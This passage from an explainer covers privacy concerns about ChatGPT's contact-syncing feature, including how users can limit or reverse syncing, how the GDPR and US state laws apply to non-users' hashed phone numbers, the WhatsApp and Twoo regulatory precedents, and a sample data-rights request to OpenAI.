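Public profiles, however, are some evidence that OpenAI plans a social network, because every social network has them. But a user who hopes for one loses almost nothing by waiting, because they can sync the day it opens and get the same suggestions. If they sync now and it never opens, OpenAI may still have their contacts' codes.

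### Sharing a link, some contacts or all of them

Sharing a ChatGPT conversation by link is the best place to start, because it doesn't involve anyone's phone number. With a personal account, anyone who has the link can see the conversation as it was when the user created or last updated the link.

A friend can forward a shared link, and BGR noted that in 2025 users found shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. It's worth rereading the whole conversation before sharing it. But the user chooses what to reveal, and sharing a link doesn't involve the other people in their address book.

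The next step up is to share only selected contacts, which a user can do on an iPhone with iOS 18 or later. If Ana picked 12 of her 300 contacts, the other 288 would stay out of OpenAI's records. Syncing might not work this way, because an app can detect that its access is limited and could block the sync. Android has usually given an app either all of a user's contacts or none.

Sharing all contacts finds the most accounts and sets up the most alerts. The main reason to do it is to find people the user wouldn't have thought to select, such as an old classmate. The upload would also include contacts such as the plumber, the dentist and people the user stopped speaking to years ago.

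The controls are in the phone's own settings, though the exact wording varies with the version and, on Android, the manufacturer:

- On an iPhone, open Settings, then Privacy & Security, then Contacts, and choose ChatGPT. The options are None, Limited Access and Full Access. With limited access, the user can change the selection on the same screen.
- On an Android phone, open Settings, then Apps, then ChatGPT, then Permissions, then Contacts, and choose whether to allow access.

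An iPhone lists an app under Contacts only after the app has requested access. If ChatGPT isn't listed, the user can't have synced from that phone's address book since installing the app.

On both systems, the permission lets the app read contacts for any purpose. This could matter if OpenAI releases the Android assistant that appeared in test code in November. Someone who let ChatGPT read their contacts so that it could phone their mother would also have given it the permission it needs to sync them. Only OpenAI's own opt-in would then stop the contacts from being synced.

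The permission also covers every account in the app. At the end of October, OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts on their phones and switch between them. OpenAI links the codes to the user who uploaded them, so anyone with separate work and personal accounts should check which one is open before syncing. They should also remember which one they used, because a request to delete the codes would have to be for the right account.

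### How to undo it

Turning off the phone's permission stops the app from reading the address book again. This is the only control for users that OpenAI lists on its help page, and the company doesn't say that it erases the codes it already has. It keeps those codes to match later, so the alerts might continue. If a user turned off access in March and got an alert in June about a contact who had just joined, they would know that OpenAI still had at least that contact's code.

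Deleting the app would also stop new uploads, but it wouldn't necessarily remove anything from OpenAI's servers. Deleting a contact from the phone may not remove that person's code from the servers either, since OpenAI doesn't say that it does.

A user who wants the codes gone can try these steps, in this order:

1. Turn off the contacts permission, so that the app can't upload the numbers again.
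2. Look for a delete button. In September OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center, which is under Settings in the phone apps and under Help in the account menu on the web. The announcement mentions memory, connected apps and account security, among other things, but not phone contacts. If OpenAI adds a button for deleting contacts, it will probably be there or in the main settings.
3. Ask for a copy of the data through OpenAI's online Privacy Portal. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* lists account details, conversation history and uploaded files among the things in the download. The codes may not be in it, so it is better to ask for them specifically.
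4. Ask OpenAI to delete all hashed phone numbers uploaded through "contact importing", to stop matching them and to confirm when it has done both. Using OpenAI's own name for the feature makes it harder to misunderstand the request.
5. Delete the account if the codes are worrying enough to justify losing everything else in it. Export any chats worth keeping first.

Deleting the account should remove the codes, because OpenAI ties them to the uploader and generally removes a deleted account's data within 30 days. But OpenAI doesn't specifically say that this data includes the codes, so it makes sense to send the request in step 4 first and wait for an answer.

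A court can also delay deletion. BGR reported that in 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted, and later relaxed part of the order. The order covered chats, but a court could require OpenAI to keep other data too.

If OpenAI ever offered syncing in Sora, those codes may already be due for deletion. OpenAI says it will permanently delete any data associated with a person's use of Sora after the closure and any final period for exporting videos. It doesn't mention contacts, so a former Sora user who remembers syncing should still ask OpenAI about them.

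Some effects are permanent. The uploader has already seen which contacts have accounts, and anyone they followed may have received a notification. A user who has synced but hasn't followed anyone can still avoid sending notifications by not following the suggested accounts.

People who have connected Google Contacts to ChatGPT need to disconnect it separately. That plugin reads contacts from their Google account, so changing the phone's permission doesn't affect it.

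### A student with 150 friends in the phone

Suppose Maya has 150 contacts in her phone, and 60 of them have OpenAI accounts linked to their phone numbers. If she syncs all her contacts, she can find out who those 60 are and follow them. OpenAI gets 150 codes, including 90 that it can't match to an account.

Maya probably just wants to prepare a presentation with five classmates, and she already has a group with them in another app. Sending them a link there would take less time than going through 60 suggestions.

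Maya should decline for now, mainly because she would gain almost nothing from syncing. The harm to most of her friends would be small, but even a small harm to 150 people is hard to justify for so little benefit.

That could change if OpenAI brought back group chats or opened an app where her friends posted, since syncing could then save her from asking dozens of people for their usernames. She could start with the 30 friends she most wants to find there. At the same match rate, she would find about 12 of them, and OpenAI would get 30 codes instead of 150.

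Sharing all 150 would be reasonable if the new product were popular with her friends and OpenAI added a delete button and a time limit for unmatched codes. She should still leave out anyone who has asked her not to pass on their number or who is hiding from somebody. On Android, where she might not be able to leave out individual contacts, one such person would be reason enough not to sync.

### A journalist or doctor with confidential contacts

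A journalist may need to hide the fact that they know a source at all. OpenAI says it doesn't take names, but that would do little to protect the source. Suppose an investigator suspects a civil servant of leaking documents to a reporter who has synced their contacts. The investigator already has the civil servant's number and gets a court order requiring OpenAI to check whether the code for that number is stored under the reporter's account.

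OpenAI could check whether the reporter's synced contacts include the civil servant's number by hashing that one number, even if it uses a secret key. A match would show that the reporter had the number, but it wouldn't prove that the civil servant leaked anything. No source reports a request like this. Phone records might reveal more to the investigator, though they might reveal nothing if the two had talked only through an encrypted app.

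A doctor who saves patients' numbers has a similar problem, because a number stored under a psychiatrist's account could suggest that its owner is a patient. A doctor who tapped "follow" on a suggested contact by mistake could also send a patient a notification. Doctors and journalists may also have professional or legal duties to keep their contacts confidential.

Both should refuse the permission completely. Sharing selected contacts would be safer than sharing everything, but one wrong tap could upload a source's number, and OpenAI describes no quick way to remove it. Both should be equally careful with the Google Contacts plugin and with the Outlook app for ChatGPT, which can look people up and manage contacts, according to OpenAI's list. These tools work with names as well as numbers, so they could reveal more than syncing does.

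If the doctor had a separate phone for work and kept only friends and family on the personal one, the choice would be much like Maya's. A matching system that stored nothing afterwards, and that outside experts had checked, would remove most of the danger from court orders and thieves. Even then, a journalist would need a much better reason to sync than OpenAI offers today.

A journalist who has already synced should turn off the permission and send the deletion request the same day. If OpenAI won't confirm that it has erased the codes, deleting the account is probably worth the inconvenience.

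Refusing to sync protects only the numbers in the journalist's phone. If a source has saved the journalist's number and turns on syncing, OpenAI will have a record of the same connection under the source's account. The journalist can't prevent this from their own phone, so they may want to ask sources not to sync, or not to save the number.

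## What people can do when someone else uploads their number

Ana decides whether to share Carla's number with OpenAI without anyone asking Carla first. Carla can only respond afterwards, by asking Ana to undo the sync or by writing to OpenAI herself.

What Carla can demand from OpenAI depends mostly on where she lives. In the EU and the UK, OpenAI needs a legal reason to keep her number in any form, and she has a right to find out what data it holds about her and to object. In the US, her rights vary by state and are generally weaker.

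### OpenAI's legal basis in Europe

The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. In its European policy, OpenAI gives two for contact syncing: its contract with the user who connects their contacts, and legitimate interests. A company relying on legitimate interests doesn't need anyone's consent, but it has to weigh its own or someone else's interests against those of the person whose data it uses.

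The contract can justify using Ana's data but not Carla's, because Carla hasn't agreed to it. On its page for non-users, OpenAI gives legitimate interests as its only legal basis, citing its own interest in providing its services and its users' interest in finding people they already know.

OpenAI doesn't claim to have Carla's consent, and Ana couldn't have given it for her. According to a European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2022) summary of a Belgian case from 2020, users who share their contact list "cannot give valid consent on behalf of non-users". The EDPB brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.

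Where Carla lives also determines which company is legally responsible for the data (the controller). OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin for people in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It names OpenAI OpCo, LLC in San Francisco for everyone else, including people in the UK. Ireland's Data Protection Commission would therefore normally lead any EU investigation, while the UK's regulator would act separately.

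WhatsApp tried to avoid this responsibility by arguing that its users were in charge of non-users' numbers and that it was only a processor, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions (The Journal, 2021). The Irish regulator rejected this because WhatsApp made all the important decisions about the data. OpenAI also decides what to upload, how to hash it and how long to keep it, so the same argument would probably fail for OpenAI.

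### Whether OpenAI's interests outweigh Carla's

Regulators test a claim of legitimate interests by asking whether the interest is acceptable, whether the company needs the data to pursue it, and whether the effect on the person outweighs the interest.

The Belgian case is the closest precedent for applying this test to OpenAI. It concerned Twoo, a social network that let users import their contacts and invite them to join. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 25/2020* (2020) quotes Twoo's notice to users, which said it would regularly import and save their contacts so that it could tell users when people they knew registered. OpenAI now says something very similar.

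OpenAI should pass the first step easily. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Belgian authority accepted that gaining members and letting users invite their friends was a legitimate interest. Helping Ana find people she knows is at least as legitimate.

The second step is much harder for OpenAI. According to the legal news site Lexgo, the Belgian authority allowed a platform to check whether a user's contacts were already members only if it deleted non-users' details immediately afterwards. The authority called this "compare and forget". Twoo had kept the details, and Hunton Andrews Kurth, another law firm, reports that the authority objected to the three-month retention period and fined the company €50,000.

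OpenAI keeps uploaded numbers in some form after comparing them with its users' numbers. Its best defence is that it has to keep something to tell Ana when Carla joins, and that it keeps much less than Twoo did. Twoo stored names and readable phone numbers, while OpenAI says it stores only hashed numbers.

However, there is another way to provide the alerts. In a later case about WhatsApp, Hungary's regulator suggested that the company compare users' address books with its member list from time to time, so it wouldn't need to store non-users' data in between. WhatsApp replied that it already used the minimum needed to update contact lists quickly and efficiently, and Ireland's regulator doubted that the method would give the same result. The EDPB didn't have enough evidence to decide who was right.

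The drawback of Hungary's method is that Ana's phone would have to send Carla's number, or a code for it, repeatedly. But a thief who copied the database between checks wouldn't get Carla's number, and Ana's phone would stop sending it once Ana deleted it or turned syncing off. The alert can easily wait a week, so it's hard to see why OpenAI needs a permanent record.

The third step is more evenly balanced. OpenAI could argue that Carla loses very little, because it doesn't take her name, doesn't describe sending her any messages, and holds a number she has already given to many people. Most people also know that their friends' apps read address books. A one-off check that kept no data would barely affect her.

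Carla has no relationship with OpenAI and probably doesn't know about the upload, so she can't object in time. OpenAI sets no time limit on keeping the codes, which also record who knows her. The alert is useful to Ana but works against Carla if she would rather not announce that she has joined. OpenAI could have reduced these problems with a deletion date and a way to opt out in advance, but it describes neither.

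On the evidence so far, OpenAI can probably justify the initial check but would have trouble justifying keeping non-users' codes indefinitely. A regulator might be more sympathetic if OpenAI showed that it used a strong secret key and deleted old codes.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an article arguing that the Belgian decision put platforms in a "near-impossible situation" because they would need non-users' consent before sending them anything. This is a fair objection when it comes to invitations, since a platform can't easily get consent from someone it isn't allowed to contact. The objection is weaker for OpenAI's feature, which can look for existing members without contacting anyone else.

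### Whether a hashed number is personal data

If OpenAI's codes were anonymous, the GDPR wouldn't apply to them and Carla would have no rights over them. The EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* page explains that data is anonymous only when its link to a person has been cut completely. If the link has just been made harder to follow, the data is pseudonymised and generally still personal.

Under the GDPR, data is personal if the company or anyone else could identify the person it relates to by means they are reasonably likely to use. European regulators applied this test to hashed phone numbers in 2021, in a case that was harder than OpenAI's appears to be. WhatsApp used a "lossy" hash, which deliberately gives several phone numbers the same code. WhatsApp said nobody could tell which number a user had uploaded, because each code stood for at least 16 numbers and it deleted the original.

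WhatsApp stored each code beside the phone numbers of the users who had uploaded a matching contact. When Carla joined, the system worked like this:

1. WhatsApp calculated the lossy code for her number and found every user linked to it.
2. It sent those users' phones a second code, called a notification hash.
3. Each phone compared this with the contacts in its own address book. If it found Carla, it asked WhatsApp to update the contact list.

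This design is more careful than storing an ordinary hash because the last part of the matching happens on the phone. The Irish regulator initially accepted that the codes weren't personal data, but regulators in several other countries objected, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

In its binding decision, the EDPB (2021) sided with the objectors. It pointed out that many of the 16 numbers might not belong to anyone, and that WhatsApp could rule out others because it already knew its own users' numbers. If ten of the 16 numbers sharing Carla's code aren't in use and five belong to WhatsApp users, the remaining number must be hers.

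The EDPB also looked at which users each code was linked to. With enough address books, that set of users becomes almost unique, which makes it easier to work out whose code it is. WhatsApp had asked why it would want to identify these people. The EDPB replied that the company's motives didn't matter, only whether it or somebody else could do so.

This reasoning applies even more strongly to OpenAI if it uses an ordinary hash, because no one else would then share Carla's code. OpenAI links its codes to uploaders too, and it hasn't said that it makes them lossy. It also gives a legal basis for the processing and tells non-users they may have rights. It wouldn't need to do either if it considered the whole process anonymous.

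A more recent ruling has made the law on pseudonymised data more flexible, but it probably doesn't help OpenAI. It concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. After the rescue of Banco Popular, the SRB collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them.

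In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who has it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) had given Deloitte pseudonymised comments. If Deloitte couldn't identify who wrote them, the comments might not be personal data in its hands. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the data. The case was about the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble the GDPR.

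OpenAI is in the SRB's position rather than Deloitte's, because it collects Carla's number, apparently in readable form, and can recalculate the code at any time. A contractor that stored the codes without the key might have a better argument that they weren't personal data in its hands.

### The WhatsApp fine and the court case

The Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021 for failing to tell people clearly what it did with their data. A&L Goodbody's *WhatsApp decision considers scope of transparency obligations under the GDPR* says the regulator had first proposed between €30 million and €50 million. The European Data Protection Board told the regulator to raise the amount. Only part of the fine concerned address books, because it covered WhatsApp's failures to inform users as well as non-users, including in its explanations of how it shared data with Facebook.

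The Irish regulator found a "total failure" by WhatsApp to give non-users the information they were entitled to. It ordered WhatsApp to write a separate notice for them and to think carefully about where to put it. Hungary's regulator objected that people who don't use WhatsApp have no reason to visit its website. The EDPB acknowledged the problem but let the order stand, although it cut the deadline for compliance from six months to three.

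OpenAI has done better than WhatsApp did, because it published a separate page for non-users at about the time it announced the feature. Carla still has to know that the page exists, and she can't learn from it how long OpenAI will keep her code. The Irish regulator also criticised WhatsApp for not meaningfully explaining to users how long it kept data after they deleted their accounts. OpenAI's general statement that it keeps data for as long as necessary might well draw the same criticism.

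The 2021 decision established that non-users' hashed numbers were still personal data and that WhatsApp had to tell people about them. It didn't settle whether WhatsApp could keep the hashed numbers, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on storing them. Germany's regulator argued that WhatsApp had no valid legal basis for keeping them. The EDPB said the concern was relevant, but it didn't have enough evidence to decide because the Irish inquiry had looked only at transparency.

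WhatsApp is still challenging the EDPB's decision. In December 2022 the EU's General Court refused to hear the case, saying WhatsApp could challenge only the Irish regulator's final decision, in an Irish court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) overturned that ruling on 10 February and sent the case back to the General Court, which now has to consider the substance, including whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR.

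WhatsApp welcomed the judgment in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026), calling the EDPB an "unelected authority" and saying businesses should be able to challenge its decisions. But the judgment only let WhatsApp bring the case, and didn't find that the EDPB was wrong about hashes. If WhatsApp eventually wins on that point, it may be because of its lossy method, and the win would then help OpenAI only if OpenAI used a similar method.

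Regulators had reached a stricter conclusion in January 2013, when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2013) and its Dutch counterpart published the results of a joint investigation into WhatsApp. They found that keeping non-users' numbers in hashed form broke both countries' laws, which allowed companies to keep information only as long as they needed it for a stated purpose. They also objected that most users couldn't use the app without sharing their whole address book.

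Both regulators applied older laws, and OpenAI's feature differs in two important ways. Ana can use ChatGPT without syncing, and OpenAI openly says it keeps the codes to send the later alerts. Still, the 2013 findings show that regulators objected to this practice well before the GDPR.

### The "matter of seconds" statement

On its page for non-users, OpenAI says people may have the right to see, correct or erase their data, and to restrict or object to its use. It adds that "your ability to exercise these rights may be limited" because contact importing lasts only "a matter of seconds".

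This is reasonable for the readable numbers, which may be gone before Carla can ask about them. But OpenAI says it may keep the hashed numbers, so it could still have hers months later, and the short upload doesn't justify refusing her request.

In the WhatsApp case, the EDPB dealt with WhatsApp's similar argument that it held non-users' actual phone numbers only briefly. The board looked at the whole process rather than that step alone, including the stored table that remained at the end, which linked codes to users.

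OpenAI might have a better argument if it said it couldn't tell which codes were Carla's, because the GDPR limits some rights when a company can't identify the person. But those rights apply again if the person supplies information that makes identification possible, and Carla can supply her phone number. Any system that can alert Ana when Carla joins can also find the codes to delete.

### How to write to OpenAI

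OpenAI accepts requests through its online Privacy Portal or by email to dsar@openai.com. Email may be easier for someone without an account, because they can describe the problem in their own words. They can also contact OpenAI's data protection officer at dpo@openai.com. If Carla lives in the EU or the UK, she could write something like this:

> I don't have an OpenAI account, but someone may have uploaded my phone number, [number with country code], through contact importing. Under Article 15 GDPR, please tell me whether you hold this number in any form, including as a hash, when and how you got it, how long you will keep it and what you have used it for. I object under Article 21 to your using it because a former partner still has my number, and I don't want them to find out if I open an account. Please stop using it while you consider my objection (Article 18). Please also erase every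 copy, including those linked to other people's accounts (Article 17), and discard the number if anyone uploads it again. Please use the number in this email only to deal with my request.

The letter asks for several things because each serves a different purpose. The request for access might show that OpenAI has nothing to erase. The objection matters most if OpenAI has a code. Once Carla objects, OpenAI has to stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests, and telling Ana about a new account is unlikely to be one. Carla has to give a reason connected to her own situation, so she should replace the example with a true one. It needn't be dramatic or include private details.

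OpenAI's policy doesn't give a deadline, but under the GDPR the company has one month to reply, or up to three in total if the request is complicated and it explains the delay within the first month. If it received Carla's email on 10 December, she should hear something by 10 January and get a full answer by 10 March at the latest. The request is normally free. It's worth keeping a dated copy.

Carla may not learn who uploaded her number. She has a right to available information about where OpenAI got it, but OpenAI also has to consider Ana's privacy. It could reasonably tell Carla only that the number came from one or more users' address books.

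Carla has to give OpenAI her number to find out whether it already has it. If OpenAI had only a hash before, it will now have the readable number, her email address and probably her name. OpenAI also says it keeps a record of each erasure request to prove it complied. Someone who wants OpenAI to know nothing about them may decide that a request isn't worth making, especially while there is no sign that ordinary users can sync their contacts.

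OpenAI needs to check that the number is Carla's. Otherwise her former partner could send the same letter to find out whether her friends use ChatGPT. But a passport wouldn't prove much, because OpenAI says it doesn't have her name to compare with it. If OpenAI asks for identification, Carla can suggest that it text her a code instead, which would show that she controls the phone without OpenAI having to collect more documents.

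People with accounts can use the same rights. Ben could object to OpenAI both storing his code under Ana's account and showing his own account to people who have his number. Since OpenAI doesn't describe a setting for this, an objection is the best way for a European user to ask. Ben should say clearly that he wants to keep his account, so that OpenAI doesn't treat his email as a request to delete it.

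If OpenAI refuses or doesn't answer, Carla can complain to the data protection regulator where she lives. The French regulator, for example, would normally work with the Irish one. She should attach her request, any reply and a copy of OpenAI's page for non-users, because OpenAI confirms there that it may keep hashed numbers.

A complaint might take a long time. The Irish regulator began its WhatsApp inquiry in December 2018 and announced the fine in September 2021. The related court case was still unfinished in February 2026, when the Court of Justice sent it back. WhatsApp was an unusually large case, though, and a regulator may be able to settle one person's request with a letter to the company.

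The decisions on WhatsApp and Twoo don't bind OpenAI directly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has complained about ChatGPT's contact syncing, because regulators handle many complaints privately and don't always announce an inquiry when it starts. If a regulator does investigate, the most useful things to request would be OpenAI's written assessment of legitimate interests, its hashing method and the age of the oldest code it holds for a non-user.

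### How to make an objection last

Deleting Carla's code helps only until someone else uploads her number. If OpenAI deletes the code stored under Ana's account today and Dan syncs his contacts tomorrow, OpenAI will create a new one under his account. Carla would have to keep writing to OpenAI without knowing when someone had uploaded her number again.

To respect her objection permanently, OpenAI would need a suppression list, which is a list of numbers it has agreed not to process. It could work like this:

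1. Carla proves that she controls her number, for example by entering a code from a text message.
2. OpenAI deletes every code for that number from its contact records.
3. It puts one keyed hash of the number on the suppression list, without linking it to any uploader.
4. Whenever someone syncs, OpenAI checks the uploaded numbers against the list and discards any that match before storing or comparing anything.

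A suppression list would protect Carla by keeping one code for her number, which would reveal only that somebody with that number objected. This exposes less about her than keeping 20 codes under 20 people's accounts, because those reveal who knows her. OpenAI should use a separate key for the list and use it for nothing else. The records it already keeps of erasure requests wouldn't protect her unless it checked them every time someone synced.

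OpenAI would also have to decide what happens if Carla later opens an account. The safest approach is to keep her out of suggestions and alerts until she chooses otherwise, because she may have objected to avoid appearing in them. If Carla gave up her number, the next owner might not understand why friends couldn't find them, so anyone who verifies the number should be able to take it off the list.

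OpenAI doesn't describe a suppression list for contact syncing. Carla can still ask it to discard her number from future uploads, and its answer will show whether it can. If OpenAI says it can only delete what it has today, she could include this in her complaint, because a right to object does little if the company processes her number again after the next upload.

### What US state laws add

The US has no single law like the GDPR, but many states have given residents privacy rights. In its May 2026 US policy, OpenAI says that, depending on where they live, people may have the right to know what data it holds about them, get a copy, and ask it to correct or delete the data. They can send requests through the same portal or email address, or use an authorised agent with signed permission. In some states, they can also appeal against a refusal.

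OpenAI warns that it may ask people without accounts for extra information and will refuse a request if it can't verify who they are. This creates the same problem as in Europe, and the same solution would work. Most of these state laws give a company 45 days to respond, with a possible extension of another 45.

Some of these laws have a gap that affects Carla. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person asking, and OpenAI got Carla's number from Ana. Carla could therefore have a right to know about the code but no clear right to have it deleted. Virginia's law is better for her on deletion because it also covers data that a company obtained about someone from elsewhere.

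Virginia and several other states make an exception for pseudonymous data, though, if the company keeps the information needed to identify the person separate and out of its own reach. OpenAI might claim this exception for hashed numbers, but it would have difficulty explaining how that information was out of reach when its own system had to recognise Carla as soon as she joined.

These laws also usually lack a general right to object like the European one, though they let people opt out of particular uses, such as selling their data or targeted advertising. A US resident can still send a version of the letter above without the GDPR articles, naming their state and asking for access and deletion. OpenAI may agree even where the law doesn't require it, since deleting one person's codes would take very little work.

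### Whether Ana has broken the law

Ana probably hasn't broken the GDPR by syncing her friends' numbers. The law doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons, such as keeping an address book. In the Twoo case, the Belgian Data Protection Authority's inspectors accepted that social media users could rely on this household exemption, but said the network couldn't. Lexgo reports that the authority confirmed the platform had to comply.

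A German court was much stricter with a WhatsApp user in 2017, and people still cite its ruling as a warning. The case in Bad Hersfeld began as a dispute over a father's visiting rights, according to a newsletter from the law firm Luther (2017). The court later considered an 11-year-old boy's use of WhatsApp, which regularly sent the company every number in his phone.

On 15 May the court ordered the boy's mother to get consent from everyone in his address book. Jacobs and Schläfer (2017), in *Use of WhatsApp violating data privacy laws*, add that she had to keep checking that all his contacts had agreed. The alternative was to remove the app from his phone, according to klicksafe's *WhatsApp* page on the ruling. Lawyers at Luther said ordinary WhatsApp users could receive formal legal warnings from their contacts.

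The ruling is weak evidence that Ana would be in legal trouble. A local family court made it while deciding what a parent should do for a child, not in a claim brought by one of the boy's contacts. It also came a year before the GDPR took effect and doesn't bind other courts. But Ana looks worse in one respect, because WhatsApp uploaded the numbers automatically as part of a service many families relied on, while she can use everything else in ChatGPT without sharing anyone's number.

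The household exemption is much less likely to protect someone who uploads work contacts. If Ana is a recruiter with 200 candidates' numbers in her phone, sharing them with OpenAI isn't a purely personal activity. She or her employer could be responsible as a controller and would need a legal basis for sharing the numbers. Wanting to see who was on ChatGPT would be a weak justification if a candidate complained. They would also need a way to tell the candidates that their numbers had been shared.

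Many people keep friends and clients in the same address book, and there is no neat legal way to divide it. If Ana can't leave out the work contacts, she shouldn't sync. An employer can block ChatGPT's access to contacts on work phones so that staff don't have to make a legal judgement when a permission prompt appears.
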